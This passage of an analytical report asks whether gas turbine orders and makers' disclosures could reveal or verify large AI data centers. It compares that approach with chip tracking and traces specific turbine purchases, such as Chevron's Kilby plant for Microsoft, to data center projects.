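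The nuclear record gives less support for relying on purchase monitoring alone. Baker finds that in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, the IAEA learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Baker does not say how often those tips were based on purchase records. In Baker's sketch for AI, the layers rated highly reliable concern chips and the machines that make them, not the monitoring of data center equipment.

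Gas turbines also have far more innocent buyers than most nuclear equipment does. Utilities almost anywhere order them as normal business, so an order isn't suspicious in itself, as an unexplained order for centrifuge parts is. A maker's records would be most useful to someone who already had a reason to suspect a particular buyer or site.

### Longer waits as a warning sign

Another version of the argument relies on delivery times, which outsiders can observe without seeing the contracts. It comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Perrigo's TIME article on the study, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quoted a warning from it.

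The study starts from China's dominance in making many electrical components American data centers need. China also has its own AI projects, and announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure within days of the launch of OpenAI's Stargate data center project. The Harrises argue that China is unlikely to put American AI companies ahead of its own projects when components are scarce. They therefore expect waits for Chinese-made generators, transformers and other critical parts to "lengthen mysteriously", which they say would be a sign that China was quietly diverting equipment to its own facilities.

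The main difficulty, acknowledged in one of the study's own footnotes, is that China would never announce such a policy if it were clever, and American buyers would blame the delays on higher demand, competing rush orders or shipping problems. They would often be right. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns on trade policy, reports waits of up to five years for large power transformers and treats them as a sign of a shortage. Longer waits at Chinese factories would be stronger evidence if comparable factories elsewhere delivered on time, although tariffs or export rules could also cause that difference.

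The warning does not mention gas turbines, and it does not apply well to them. None of the three large makers is Chinese, so a longer queue at GE Vernova would not indicate that China was keeping turbines for itself. A single secret buyer would also have little effect on the queue. At its current rate, GE Vernova takes less than three days to produce the 130 MW of turbines needed to power 100,000 H100s. Even a secret 1 GW order would take up only about 18 days of production, in a queue several years long. The order growth that the makers have openly reported is more than enough to explain the longer waits since 2024.

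### Order books as a measure of total demand

Turbine makers describe a market with many kinds of customer. *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker* (Storrow, 2026) reports that on GE Vernova's July 2026 earnings call, Strazik attributed rising electricity demand to economic growth, grid modernization, electrification and the need for reliable power, as well as to data centers. The company had just reported 113 gas turbine orders for the quarter, up from 47 a year earlier. Most came from North America, but executives also highlighted deals in the Middle East and South America. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Strazik described an increasingly diverse customer base that included data centers.

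GE Vernova (2025) had given investors a similar picture in December 2025, describing utilities with larger investment budgets than traditional oil and gas companies, hyperscalers that buy directly from the company, and governments that want new capacity for resilience and national security. Only the hyperscalers have an obvious connection to AI. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' chief executive has made a similar point.

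On this account, an order book is a good measure of how much gas-fired capacity the world wants, but it can't reliably be used to tell which buyers want it for AI. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, GE Vernova's signings fell by more capacity than almost any single AI campus needs, so someone who saw only the totals could not tell a new campus from a few national power projects like the Vietnamese plants.

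Better access to the makers' records would not entirely solve this problem. When a utility buys a turbine for its grid, the electricity goes to homes, factories and data centers together. The utility may be expanding because of one data center, several, or because old coal plants are closing at the same time. The turbine may then not be for any particular customer, even in the utility's own planning documents. This is probably the best argument for the total-demand view, because it does not depend on gaps in the makers' records.

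The makers' account warrants some caution because investors worry that AI spending could collapse, so a turbine maker benefits from describing its demand as broad. Press coverage often gives data centers a larger role than the makers do. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), relaying a report by Datacenter Dynamics, named data centers as the main driver of growth in GE Vernova's orders, which had brought its company-wide backlog to $197 billion. Storrow called the company a key indicator of how energy companies plan to meet data centers' demand.

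Both accounts could be right, because one mostly describes the whole order book and the other describes its growth. Suppose data centers accounted for 10 GW of GE Vernova's 62 GW under contract in September 2025 and 40 GW of its 122 GW a year later. They would then account for half of the growth but only a third of the later total. Figures like these would be good evidence that AI was raising demand for turbines, but they would not identify any company or site.

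### Tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that countries should follow AI chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. They do not discuss gas turbines, but the part of their argument about electricity applies to turbines quite directly.

Scher and Thiergart's main concern is distributed training, in which several separate data centers work on the same AI model. A government that wanted to use 100,000 H100s in secret could divide them among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to be a useful sign of a secret data center. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, so many existing sites could hold such a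 cluster. They say a government could easily afford to split up the work even if doing so added 30% to the cost.

A single site with 100,000 chips could justify a large turbine order. If the same chips were split across 20 sites, each site would need much less than the output of one typical aeroderivative turbine. A utility connection or a few piston engines would be enough for each, and the three large turbine makers might have no record of the project.

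Scher and Thiergart also note that chips' performance per watt has been improving about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would improve roughly tenfold over the five years between a turbine order and a working plant. Computing that needs 130 MW when the buyer orders the turbine would need only about 12 MW when the turbine starts. In practice, companies tend to use better chips to do more computing, and Scher and Thiergart expect the largest data centers to keep needing a lot of power. The improvement matters more for a government that wants a fixed amount of computing and wants to keep it small enough to hide.

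They next argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an AI agreement would regulate. They cite figures showing that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, although that share has probably fallen since. Inspectors who visited every sizable data center would waste much of their time, ask for access to some sensitive government sites, and still have to look for AI chips once inside. Turbines are even further removed from what an agreement would regulate, since many never supply a data center.

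Finally, chip production is concentrated enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect chip tracking to remain workable even if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing. Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that purchase records give some assurance even against secret state projects, because classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

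The large-turbine business is about as concentrated as parts of the chip industry, but large turbines have substitutes. A cluster can run on power from the grid, small turbines, piston engines or batteries charged by solar panels, but it cannot run without AI chips. If a company has not ordered large turbines, that is therefore weak evidence that it is not building a cluster. A complete record of chip sales with none to that company would be strong evidence.

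Scher and Thiergart still think international agreements would benefit from monitoring data center construction as well as chips, and that monitoring data centers alone might be enough when nobody is trying very hard to hide, as in domestic regulation. Most American AI companies aren't trying very hard to hide. They want to keep some plans from competitors, but they need permits, gas and financing, and few would pay much more to conceal a site. Distributed training is therefore a strong objection when the concern is a secret government program, but a much weaker one when a company is building a gigawatt campus in Texas.

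Chip records can show who owns the computing power, but ownership alone does not reveal where a company is building a power plant or how large a campus it expects to have in 2031. Inspectors who look for large loads in utilities' records may also miss a data center that generates its own electricity. Turbine sales could reveal some of these data centers, provided the turbines come from makers whose records are available.

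### Four questions that divide the views

**Can anyone identify the buyers?** The case for using supplier records depends on their naming the company that will use the electricity, but a contract may name only a developer or a utility. If developers and utilities buy most of the turbines for AI, the total-demand view is right about the order books, and possibly about the contracts too. If hyperscalers and their known partners buy most of them directly, even public announcements could reveal a lot.

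**Do AI builders need these makers' turbines?** Utility Dive reports that Strazik said aeroderivatives have a short-term advantage because data centers are in a hurry, but that heavy-duty turbines will win in the 2030s because they are cheaper to run. He also played down competition from mobile gas generators and fuel cells, which he said cost more per megawatt and use more expensive fuel. He heads a turbine company, so he has an interest in that forecast. The more AI builders turn to other equipment, the more clusters will be missing from the three makers' records.

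**Do reservations become power plants?** If reservations usually lead to plants, they indicate new computing capacity several years ahead. If customers often give up their slots, sell them or wait years before building, a reservation made in 2026 is better evidence of what the customer hopes to build than of what plants it will have in 2031. The total-demand view has the same problem, since abandoned reservations would overstate the demand for power.

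**Do the records add anything to other evidence?** A turbine order is of little use to an investigator who has already seen the plant's air permit, site photographs and chip records. It is more valuable if it comes to light a year before the permit application, or if it leads to a plant that the other sources missed. Investigators can test how much the orders add by comparing, for projects whose history is now public, when the turbine purchase became known with when the other evidence appeared.

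## What the makers disclose about their buyers

GE Vernova divides its gas turbine buyers into "traditional" customers and data centers, and puts the data center share at about 20%. Siemens Energy has mentioned data center orders in some quarters but combined them with other demand, and Mitsubishi has described its customers in general terms. These statements are useful for judging how much AI adds to the order books, but much less useful for identifying the AI buyers, because each covers a whole group of customers.

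### GE Vernova's 20%

In October 2026, GE Vernova had about 100 gas customers in 25 countries. According to Ehsan, about 80% were traditional customers such as utilities, and 20% were buying for data centers. If that is right, about 20 customers wanted turbines for data centers, but they could account for almost any share of the gigawatts in the backlog.

On GE Vernova's July call, Strazik first gave the total gigawatts under contract, then mentioned about 100 customers in 26 countries, "of which approximately 80% are traditional customers". The 80% could describe either the customers or the gigawatts.

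Strazik had been clearer in April. He said that about 80% of "total gigawatts under contract" were with traditional customers and 20% explicitly supported data centers (GE Vernova, 2026). Later in the call he said that about 20% of the company's 100 GW was "direct to the data centers". The company seems unlikely to have changed its method between April and July without telling investors, so the 20% is probably a share of gigawatts. If so, data centers accounted for about 24 GW of the 122 GW under contract in October.

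Executives have described the data center group differently over time, as the table shows.

| Date | What the executives counted | Share | Implied amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Reservations "aligned" with data centers | one-third of 21 GW | 7 GW |
| December 2025 | Hyperscalers | 10% of backlog | 3 GW or 6 GW |
| April 2026 | Contracts "explicitly supporting" data centers | 20% of 100 GW | 20 GW |
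| July 2026 | Contracts for data centers | 20% of 116 GW | 23 GW |
| October 2026 | Contracts for data centers | 20% of 122 GW | 24 GW |

The first row comes from Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025), in which Eric Gray, the head of GE Vernova's gas power business, called data centers "one of the smaller slivers" of demand. The second row, from GE Vernova's investor event transcript (2025), has two possible amounts because Strazik may have meant only firm orders or the total.

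The calculation for firm orders uses the balance at the end of September 2025. GE Vernova's *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026) lists 33 GW of firm orders and 29 GW of reservations at that date, the reverse of the split that Utility Dive reported in 2025. The company's own figures are the better authority. Based on them, firm orders grew by 20 GW and reservations by 34 GW from the end of September 2025 to June 2026, and reservations rose from 47% to 54% of the total.

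The changes in wording matter because many plants for data centers belong to companies other than hyperscalers. Axios reported that Chevron was planning power plants dedicated to data centers, with seven large turbines from GE Vernova. Those turbines could reasonably count as "aligned" with data centers, but Chevron is an oil company, so a count limited to hyperscaler customers would leave them out. Part of the rise from 10% in December to 20% in April could therefore come from a broader definition.

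Most of the rise could still be real. Strazik said in December that hyperscalers might make up a little more than a third of that quarter's new gas contracts. GE Vernova signed 24 GW in the quarter, and a third of that is 8 GW. With an earlier 6 GW, the total is 14 GW, or 17% of the 83 GW under contract at the end of the year. If shipments are ignored, data centers would then have needed only 6 GW of the 21 GW signed in the first quarter of 2026 to reach 20 GW.

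Strazik expected the share to keep growing. In December he projected that hyperscalers would make up about a third of the gas business. A month later he told Bloomberg that Big Tech could be 25% of the customer base in 2026, up from 10% in 2025 and a negligible amount in 2024, according to Energy Central's *AI Boom Shifts the Mix of GE Vernova’s Customers, CEO Says*. But the reported share was about 20% in April, July and October.

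The company rounds the data center share, so the published percentages cannot distinguish a flat market from one growing almost as fast as Strazik predicted. If the share stayed at 20%, data centers took only about a fifth of the 31 GW signed from April to September. If it rose from 18% to 22%, the data center total rose from 18 GW to 27 GW, and data centers took close to 30% of the new contracts.

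Ehsan also reports more than $6 billion of data center orders across GE Vernova so far in 2026. The company's Electrification business, which sells transformers, switchgear and other electrical equipment, had taken over $5 billion of data center orders by the end of June, so most of the money was for equipment that distributes power rather than turbines.

### How many AI campuses 24 GW could supply

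The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, built by xAI. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated its IT power, which covers the computers but not cooling, at 946 MW. GE Vernova's 24 GW is more than 25 times as much.

The 24 GW of turbines could run fewer such campuses. If cooling and other equipment add a quarter to the load, a campus the size of Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 GW. If one turbine in three is a spare, it needs about 1.8 GW of turbines. On those assumptions, 24 GW would supply about 14 campuses in simple cycle, or about 20 if every plant also had steam turbines.

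The comparison also mixes a data center that was already running with turbines that GE Vernova will deliver over roughly the next six years. In June, more than half of the company's total was reservations, and some of those customers may never build. The company also does not disclose how the 24 GW is divided among sites. It could supply five campuses of almost 5 GW each or a hundred of about 240 MW each, and the larger campuses could run much larger clusters.

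### Data center orders at Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

The highest data center share reported for any of the three makers is around 60%, at Siemens Energy, but the source's wording is ambiguous. In August 2025, Energy Connects described strong demand from data center operators in the United States, "which accounted for around 60% of the gas-turbine orders" in the first nine months of the fiscal year. "Which" could refer to the data center operators or to the United States as a whole. Orders in that period totaled 14 GW, so a 60% share would be about 8.4 GW.

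The second reading is more likely. According to a transcript in the Danish business publication Økonomisk Ugebrev, Siemens Energy said on its earnings call that month that 35% of the whole group's orders in the quarter came from the United States, and that the share was higher in Gas Services, the division that sells turbines. A US share of around 60% for turbines would fit that statement.

Later figures also suggest that 60% is best treated as an upper limit on US data centers' share of turbine orders. From October to December 2025, Siemens Energy's Gas Services division took 40% of its orders from the United States and 35% from Europe, according to tED magazine's *Siemens Energy Reports Q1 FY 2026 Earnings*. If US data centers alone had placed 60% of turbine orders earlier in the year, the share for the entire country would have had to fall from at least 60% to 40% within months. The figures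 don't rule this out, because such a fall could happen in a single quarter and the division's orders may include service work as well as turbines.

Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy told reporters in August 2026 that data center operators and Middle East customers together placed about half of the company's 15 GW of gas turbine orders from April to June, or about 7.5 GW. Steitz and Käckenhoff's *AI data centres, Middle East demand drive record quarter at Siemens Energy* does not give each group's share. If Middle East customers placed 15% of all orders, data centers placed about 5 GW. If the Middle East share was 35%, data centers placed about 2 GW. The two groups could also overlap, since a data center in Abu Dhabi belongs to both.

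The data center share of Mitsubishi's orders is harder to estimate. Its chief executive, Eisaku Ito, has played down the company's dependence on data centers, which suggests that they place a minority of its orders. But he was defending a plan to double capacity, and his remarks would be consistent with a share of either 10% or 40%. Mitsubishi's reported 35 GW backlog also covers only large turbines, so a percentage based on it would miss the smaller machines that data centers buy as bridging power.

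### Why the data center share could be too low or too high

GE Vernova's 20% figure probably understates the demand that data centers create, because utilities also buy turbines to serve them through the grid. An order from a cooperative such as Oglethorpe Power would presumably count as traditional, even if a new data center was the main reason for it. Traditional customers accounted for about 98 GW of the company's October total. If a quarter of that was ultimately for data centers, the data center total would double to about 49 GW.

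GE Vernova's sales of electrical equipment provide a rough check. In July, Strazik said that the company could currently supply about $300 million of this equipment per gigawatt of data center. At that rate, the $5 billion of orders in the first half of 2026 would equip about 17 GW of data centers. In the same six months, customers of all kinds signed for 41 GW of gas turbines. Data centers would account for about 8 GW of that if their share were 20%, or about 14 GW if it were a third. GE Vernova therefore seems to be equipping some data centers that will get their power from the grid or from other companies' generators.

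The check depends heavily on the figure of $300 million per gigawatt. An analyst on the call thought the orders implied much more equipment per gigawatt than the company had originally estimated. At $600 million per gigawatt, the same orders would equip only about 8 GW of data centers, and the gap could disappear.

The share could also be too high, because some developers reserve turbines before they have a tenant. If three developers each reserve 1 GW in the hope of signing the same hyperscaler, which needs only one campus, a maker could record 3 GW of data center demand even though the hyperscaler will use at most 1 GW. The two unsuccessful developers might find other tenants, sell power to the grid or give up their slots.

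A data center order may have little to do with AI. Data centers also store files, run websites and process payments, and the makers' categories do not separate this work from AI. Some campuses also buy two sets of turbines, one for bridging power (a temporary supply) and one for permanent power, which further inflates the gigawatts attributed to data centers.

These errors probably affect firm orders and reservations differently. Speculative projects are more common among reservations, since GE Vernova counts a turbine as a firm order only when the customer has a firm path to a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Utilities that buy for the grid are in both groups. The data center share of firm orders is therefore more likely to be too low, while the share of reservations could be too high or too low.

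GE Vernova has proposed framework agreements that would make the reservations even harder to interpret. A hyperscaler would commit to a minimum volume for 2031 to 2035 and decide later where the turbines would go and who would build and operate the plants. Strazik expected to sign at least two in 2026 but had not closed any by late April. Such an agreement would be strong evidence that a particular company wanted gas power in the 2030s, but it would not show where the plants would be. If the hyperscaler later passed the turbines to a developer or utility, they could also move to a different customer category.

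### Demand from outside the AI industry

Many turbine orders are for purposes other than powering AI data centers. In July, Strazik said that GE Vernova had more than 10 GW of its largest class of turbines running or under contract in Taiwan. Taiwan has been replacing coal plants with gas and closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. Some of its electricity goes to factories that make AI chips, but these turbines do not power AI clusters.

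In Saudi Arabia, new gas plants can replace older ones that burn oil. Saudi companies announced up to $14.2 billion of planned business with GE Vernova during President Trump's visit in May 2025, according to Axios, though that figure covers more than gas turbines. Strazik said in July that demand there remained strong and that the company was in discussions in Mexico, where the government is rebuilding the grid. GE Vernova also signed contracts in Qatar that quarter.

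Security is another reason for buying. Steitz and Käckenhoff report that Middle East governments ordered more power equipment because the Iran war showed how vulnerable their infrastructure was. On one of its calls, Siemens Energy named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Qatar as important markets and described discussions about making the region's energy system more resilient.

European countries mostly want gas turbines to replace coal and to generate power when wind and solar output is low. Europe accounted for 35% of Siemens Energy's gas orders in late 2025, almost as much as the US. Some buyers elsewhere have similar reasons. Axios describes a project in Queensland, Australia, that would use surplus renewable power to make hydrogen, store it, and burn it with natural gas in GE Vernova aeroderivative turbines.

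An outsider can't identify American orders from a turbine's frequency alone. A 60-hertz turbine could also be for Taiwan, Saudi Arabia, Mexico or Brazil, which use the same frequency as the United States. Counting only 60-hertz orders would exclude buyers in Europe, Vietnam and Qatar but still include several large groups of buyers with no connection to American AI companies.

Bruch said in August 2026 that many other buyers had postponed decisions because so much capacity had gone to data centers and the United States, and that demand from Asia and the Middle East was now rising, Utility Dive reported. He still expected the United States to account for about half of a market of up to 120 GW a year. If the postponed orders arrive in 2027, data centers' share of orders could fall even if they buy as many turbines as before. A smaller share would therefore be weak evidence of an AI slowdown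 unless the gigawatts ordered for data centers also fell.

### What the makers know about each sale

A maker has to know far more about its buyer to build and deliver a turbine than it tells investors. The table compares what GE Vernova publishes with what its contracts and project files would normally contain.

| Detail | Published for the order book | In the company's own records |
| --- | --- | --- |
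| Buyer | Number of customers and countries, and two broad categories | Legal name of the buyer, and often the user of the power |
| Site | Some of the countries where customers signed | Exact location, once the customer has chosen it |
| Slot date | Latest year sold and rough space left in some years | Planned delivery date of each turbine |
| Model | Quarterly unit counts and totals for the HA class | Model, frequency and steam equipment for each project |
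| Price | Average change per kilowatt | Price, deposit and payment dates for each contract |

The published information is mostly what investors need to forecast profits. GE Vernova does not report gas orders separately, but on the April call its chief financial officer, Ken Parks, explained how to estimate turbine prices. Investors could take the Power business's orders, subtract a couple of hundred million dollars for other equipment, and divide the rest by the gigawatts ordered. They have no similar way to identify the buyers.

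Average contract sizes add only a little information about who the buyers are. With 122 GW spread over about 100 customers, the average customer has 1.2 GW under contract. In December, Strazik said that customers numbering "in the mid-teens" had signed for 18 GW, which is also about 1.2 GW each. But one hyperscaler could have taken 6 GW of the 18 while a dozen small utilities took 1 GW each.

GE Vernova sometimes knows about the data center itself as well. In the first quarter of 2026, it sold its first energy management system for a data center as part of a project that also included gas turbines and a substation. The system coordinates the company's equipment with the data center's power needs. To design it, engineers would need to know how large the load is and how quickly it changes. Those details would be much better evidence of an AI cluster than a turbine contract, since large training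 runs can make a data center's power use rise and fall sharply.

Records of reservations contain less detail than records of firm orders. The site may be undecided, and the legal buyer may be a company created for one project, with a name that few outsiders would recognize. Siemens Energy has described the general terms it was discussing, a payment of 10% to 20% that the customer loses if it does not buy the turbine. The company presumably knows who paid, but the payer could be an investor or a developer acting for a client that the company has never met.

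### Securities rules and confidentiality

Securities law does not require the makers to publish a customer list. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but it does not have to name that customer. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries follow international standards with the same rule. All three makers must also report the total value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled.

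Few turbine buyers would reach the 10% threshold. In July, GE Vernova expected 2026 revenue of about $46 billion, so one customer would have to provide about $4.6 billion. Strazik's cost estimates put the company's equipment at roughly $830 to $1,000 per kilowatt of combined-cycle plant. At that price, $4.6 billion in a single year's revenue would cover equipment for about 5 GW of such plants. A hyperscaler that bought 2 GW a year would stay well below the threshold unless it also bought a great deal of other equipment.

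Turbine makers rarely have to disclose individual contracts publicly. A US-listed company normally has four business days to report a major contract outside its ordinary business, but selling turbines is GE Vernova's ordinary business. In the European Union, Siemens Energy must promptly publish inside information that could significantly move its share price, but a single turbine order is unlikely to do that when the company's backlog is €164 billion.

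Disclosure rules can require more of buyers than of turbine makers, especially when the buyer is small. In the United States, a listed company may have to file an equipment contract worth more than 15% of its fixed assets. GE Vernova's equipment for a plant with one 7HA.02 costs around $500 million, which would exceed that threshold for a company with less than about $3.3 billion of fixed assets. The same purchase would fall far below it for a hyperscaler with well over $100 billion. Private developers usually have no duty to disclose such contracts to the public. Securities filings are therefore more likely to reveal purchases by small listed power producers than by the largest AI companies.

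Contracts for large power equipment also usually prevent either side from revealing the terms, or using the other's name in publicity, without permission. But they normally allow disclosures that the law requires, so a government with the necessary legal powers could still obtain a maker's records.

What becomes public about other buyers depends largely on whether they permit disclosure. A developer looking for tenants or lenders has good reason to announce that it has secured turbines, because they are scarce and having them makes its project more credible. A hyperscaler still negotiating for land has reason to stay quiet, since publicity could raise the price and alert competitors. Announced purchases therefore overrepresent projects whose developers want publicity and underrepresent those whose owners already have the money and the chips.

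## Turbine purchases traced to particular data centers

Because the makers rarely name their customers, outsiders have to trace a turbine to a data center through buyers' announcements, permits and utility filings. Four purchases show how much outsiders can learn from these sources. An oil company and an investment firm made the first, a site developer the second, a power producer the third and a regulated utility the fourth. The first three deals became public before outsiders knew which company would use the power. The first public sign of the fourth was the utility's request to its regulator.

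### Chevron, Engine No. 1 and Microsoft

On January 28, 2025, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced a venture with GE Vernova to build gas plants next to data centers. They planned to use seven 7HA turbines in the Southeast, Midwest and West but had not chosen any sites, according to Fortune (2025). The oil industry magazine JPT reported a planned capacity of up to 4 GW, with turbine deliveries starting in late 2026. Turbomachinery Magazine reported that the venture had slot reservation agreements. The public therefore knew which turbines the venture planned to use and roughly when they would arrive, but not where they would go or who would use the power.

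In Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), Brian Boland, chief financial officer of Engine No. 1's power development arm, Joulent, said the firm had secured about 4 GW of turbines over the previous three years, before it teamed up with Chevron. It had also secured transformers and breakers. Boland called this early buying "critical" to meeting Microsoft's 2028 schedule. The first reservations could therefore date back to mid-2023, a year and a half before the public announcement.

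The site appeared in public records on October 17, 2025, almost nine months after the announcement, when a company called Energy Forge One LLC applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for an air permit. TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit (NORI)* gave road directions and map coordinates for a site near Pecos in Reeves County. It described the project only as an electric power generation facility and did not mention Chevron, Microsoft or a data center, but the company's contact address was 1500 Louisiana Street in Houston, a tower that Chevron owns. A search of Texas permit notices for AI projects could easily have missed the site, although someone already looking for the seven turbines could have made the connection quickly from the address.

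The plant, named Kilby, entered the queue to connect to ERCOT, the main Texas grid, on October 21, according to Infrasure's *Kilby1 Part 1 Small Block Simple Cycle (ERCOT-27INR0572)*. The Texas Comptroller's *Application Details* page shows that the state posted Energy Forge One's tax break request on November 10. California Insider reported that Chevron said in the request that it had ordered seven GE Vernova turbines for its data center plans and would use five of them in West Texas. If Chevron used "ordered" as the makers do, the reservations had become firm orders by then. Chevron also publicly named West Texas that month.

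Microsoft was the last company to be publicly named. Fortune (2026) reported on April 1, 2026, 14 months after the turbine announcement, that Microsoft had entered exclusive talks with Chevron. The two companies signed a 20-year power contract on June 22, according to Power Online's *Chevron Signs 20-Year Power Agreement With Microsoft For West Texas Data Center* (2026). The newsletter writer lanin, in *What Microsoft and Chevron Left Out of the Pecos Headlines*, calls Kilby a clean example of a project that was visible well in advance to people who watched the right filings. That description fits the power plant, but Microsoft does not appear in lanin's own timeline until April 2026.

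The records also disagree about Kilby's size. Chevron says 2.67 GW, while lanin gives about 2.6 GW for the permit application. Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant*, which draws on later permit documents, lists the following equipment:

| Equipment | Output (MW) |
| --- | --- |
| Two combined-cycle units, each with one large turbine | 1,111 |
| Three 7HA.02 turbines in simple cycle | 990 |
| Twelve Solar Turbines Titan 350 units | 373 |
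| Twenty-nine Solar Turbines Titan 130 units | 393 |
| Total | 2,868 |

Sources give different capacities for the same three turbines. The permit documents list the simple-cycle 7HA.02s at 990 MW, while Infrasure's *Kilby1 Part 4 Large Block Simple Cycle (ERCOT-28INR0459)* lists a 950 MW block that is almost certainly the same group. At GE Vernova's catalog rating, the total would be about 1,150 MW. The lower figures are probably closer to what Microsoft can expect in a West Texas summer. The number and model of the turbines are more reliable than megawatts for matching a maker's records with permits.

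Microsoft expects the campus to add about 2 GW to its data center capacity, according to Chemical Processing. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that could power about a million AI chips. The plant's capacity exceeds this load by at least a third because Kilby will start without a grid connection and needs spare turbines. Kilby will also use batteries to absorb sudden changes in the data center's demand.

As of late 2026, Kilby had a customer but no reported final investment decision. World Oil's *Chevron signs 20-year Microsoft power deal for West Texas AI project* reports that Chevron expected to decide by the end of the year and deliver the first power in 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026) reported that construction had not started in June, and Global Energy Monitor still lists the plant as pre-construction. Its air permit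 status is less clear. TCEQ still treated it as a proposal at a public meeting on June 10, and Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) reports that the regulator resumed permitting for data centers across Texas in mid-November.

### Homer City's seven turbines

Homer City, in western Pennsylvania, had the state's largest coal-fired power station until it closed in 2023. On April 2, 2025, its owner, Homer City Redevelopment, and the construction company Kiewit announced they would turn the site into a data center campus with its own gas plant. The plant would produce up to 4.5 GW from seven GE Vernova turbines, with the first to be delivered in 2026, according to GE Vernova's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit announce country’s largest natural gas-powered data center* (2025). The developer said the campus was for AI and high-performance computing but had not named a tenant.

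The developer announced the turbine deal and the plant together, so the deal gave the public almost no advance notice of the plant. The state received the permit application only two days later. In its permit review, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (2025) identifies the turbines as 7HA.02s and gives the street address of the old coal plant.

The 4.5 GW figure is higher than the turbines' catalog rating, which is about 4.0 GW for seven 7HA.02s in combined cycle. The difference may come from extra burners in the exhaust ducts, a common way to make more steam when demand is high. GE Vernova leaves out steam turbines when it counts gigawatts under contract, so this purchase adds only about 2.7 GW to its total.

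A plant at Homer City depends less on a data center than Kilby does. The site still has transmission lines to New York's grid and to PJM's, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, according to Fierce Network's *PA set to be home to largest natural gas-powered AI data center*. The owner could sell power to either grid if tenants came late or never came. The seven turbines are therefore strong evidence that the developer wanted a very large power plant, but weaker evidence that a large AI cluster will operate there.

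The state finished its permit review in November 2025. Reuters had reported in April that the project should begin producing power by 2027. It is unclear whether the developer has signed a tenant since then, or how much of the equipment GE Vernova has delivered.

### NRG's reservations ahead of its customers

In February 2025, the Texas power producer NRG Energy announced a partnership with GE Vernova and Kiewit to build four combined-cycle projects, totaling more than 5 GW, for the ERCOT and PJM grids. NRG had reserved slots for two 7HA turbines for the first 1.2 GW, which it expected to start up in 2029, according to the companies' release on Business Wire. Another 1.2 GW was planned by 2030 and 3 GW between 2030 and 2032, according to Utility Dive (2025).

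If each turbine supports 600 MW, as in the first project, the full 5.4 GW would need nine turbines. The announcement covers two of them, less than a quarter of the plan. GE Vernova's records would show whether NRG had reserved the other seven or only discussed them.

At about the same time, NRG also announced letters of intent with two prospective customers, PowLan for 500 MW and Menlo Equities for 300 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics. Either side can usually withdraw from a letter of intent. Both companies are data center developers, so they might still have to find firms to install the chips. NRG has not publicly linked either letter to the two reserved turbines.

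In November 2025, NRG's then chief executive, Lawrence Coben, said the company expected to announce a data center agreement connected with the turbine partnership in 2026. An analyst asked whether NRG had to use the equipment by a certain date or lose it, according to Utility Dive's *Big bets on building, acquiring gas*. Coben replied that the company had not disclosed a time frame but would meet every deadline in the agreement. His answer implies that the agreement has deadlines, which matter in judging how serious the reservation is.

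Two permit applications from NRG may show where the turbines are going. On September 19, 2025, NRG applied to build a plant of about 2 GW near Tolar, southwest of Fort Worth, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Application filed to build massive natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). In April 2026, the company gave notice of a second application, for the NRG Prairie Energy Center near Grandview, in TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit (NORI)* (2026).

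The Tolar plant would have two combined-cycle turbines, the same number that NRG reserved. But two 7HAs with a steam turbine would produce about 1.2 or 1.3 GW, far less than 2 GW. NRG may have enlarged the project, or the report may use "turbine" for a larger unit. The two reserved turbines could also be for the Prairie plant or for a site in the PJM region. Both applications carry NRG's name, unlike Energy Forge One's, so an outsider can easily find NRG's projects but cannot tell which one a turbine is for.

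In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described the 5.4 GW of turbines as being for data center campuses but did not link them to a particular campus. No tenant has been publicly confirmed for the two reserved turbines.

### Entergy's plants for Meta

Entergy Louisiana is a regulated utility, so it needs a state commission's approval before it can build a power plant and recover the cost from customers. In October 2024, it asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three combined-cycle units for a large new data center in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. Meta announced that December that it was building the data center. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

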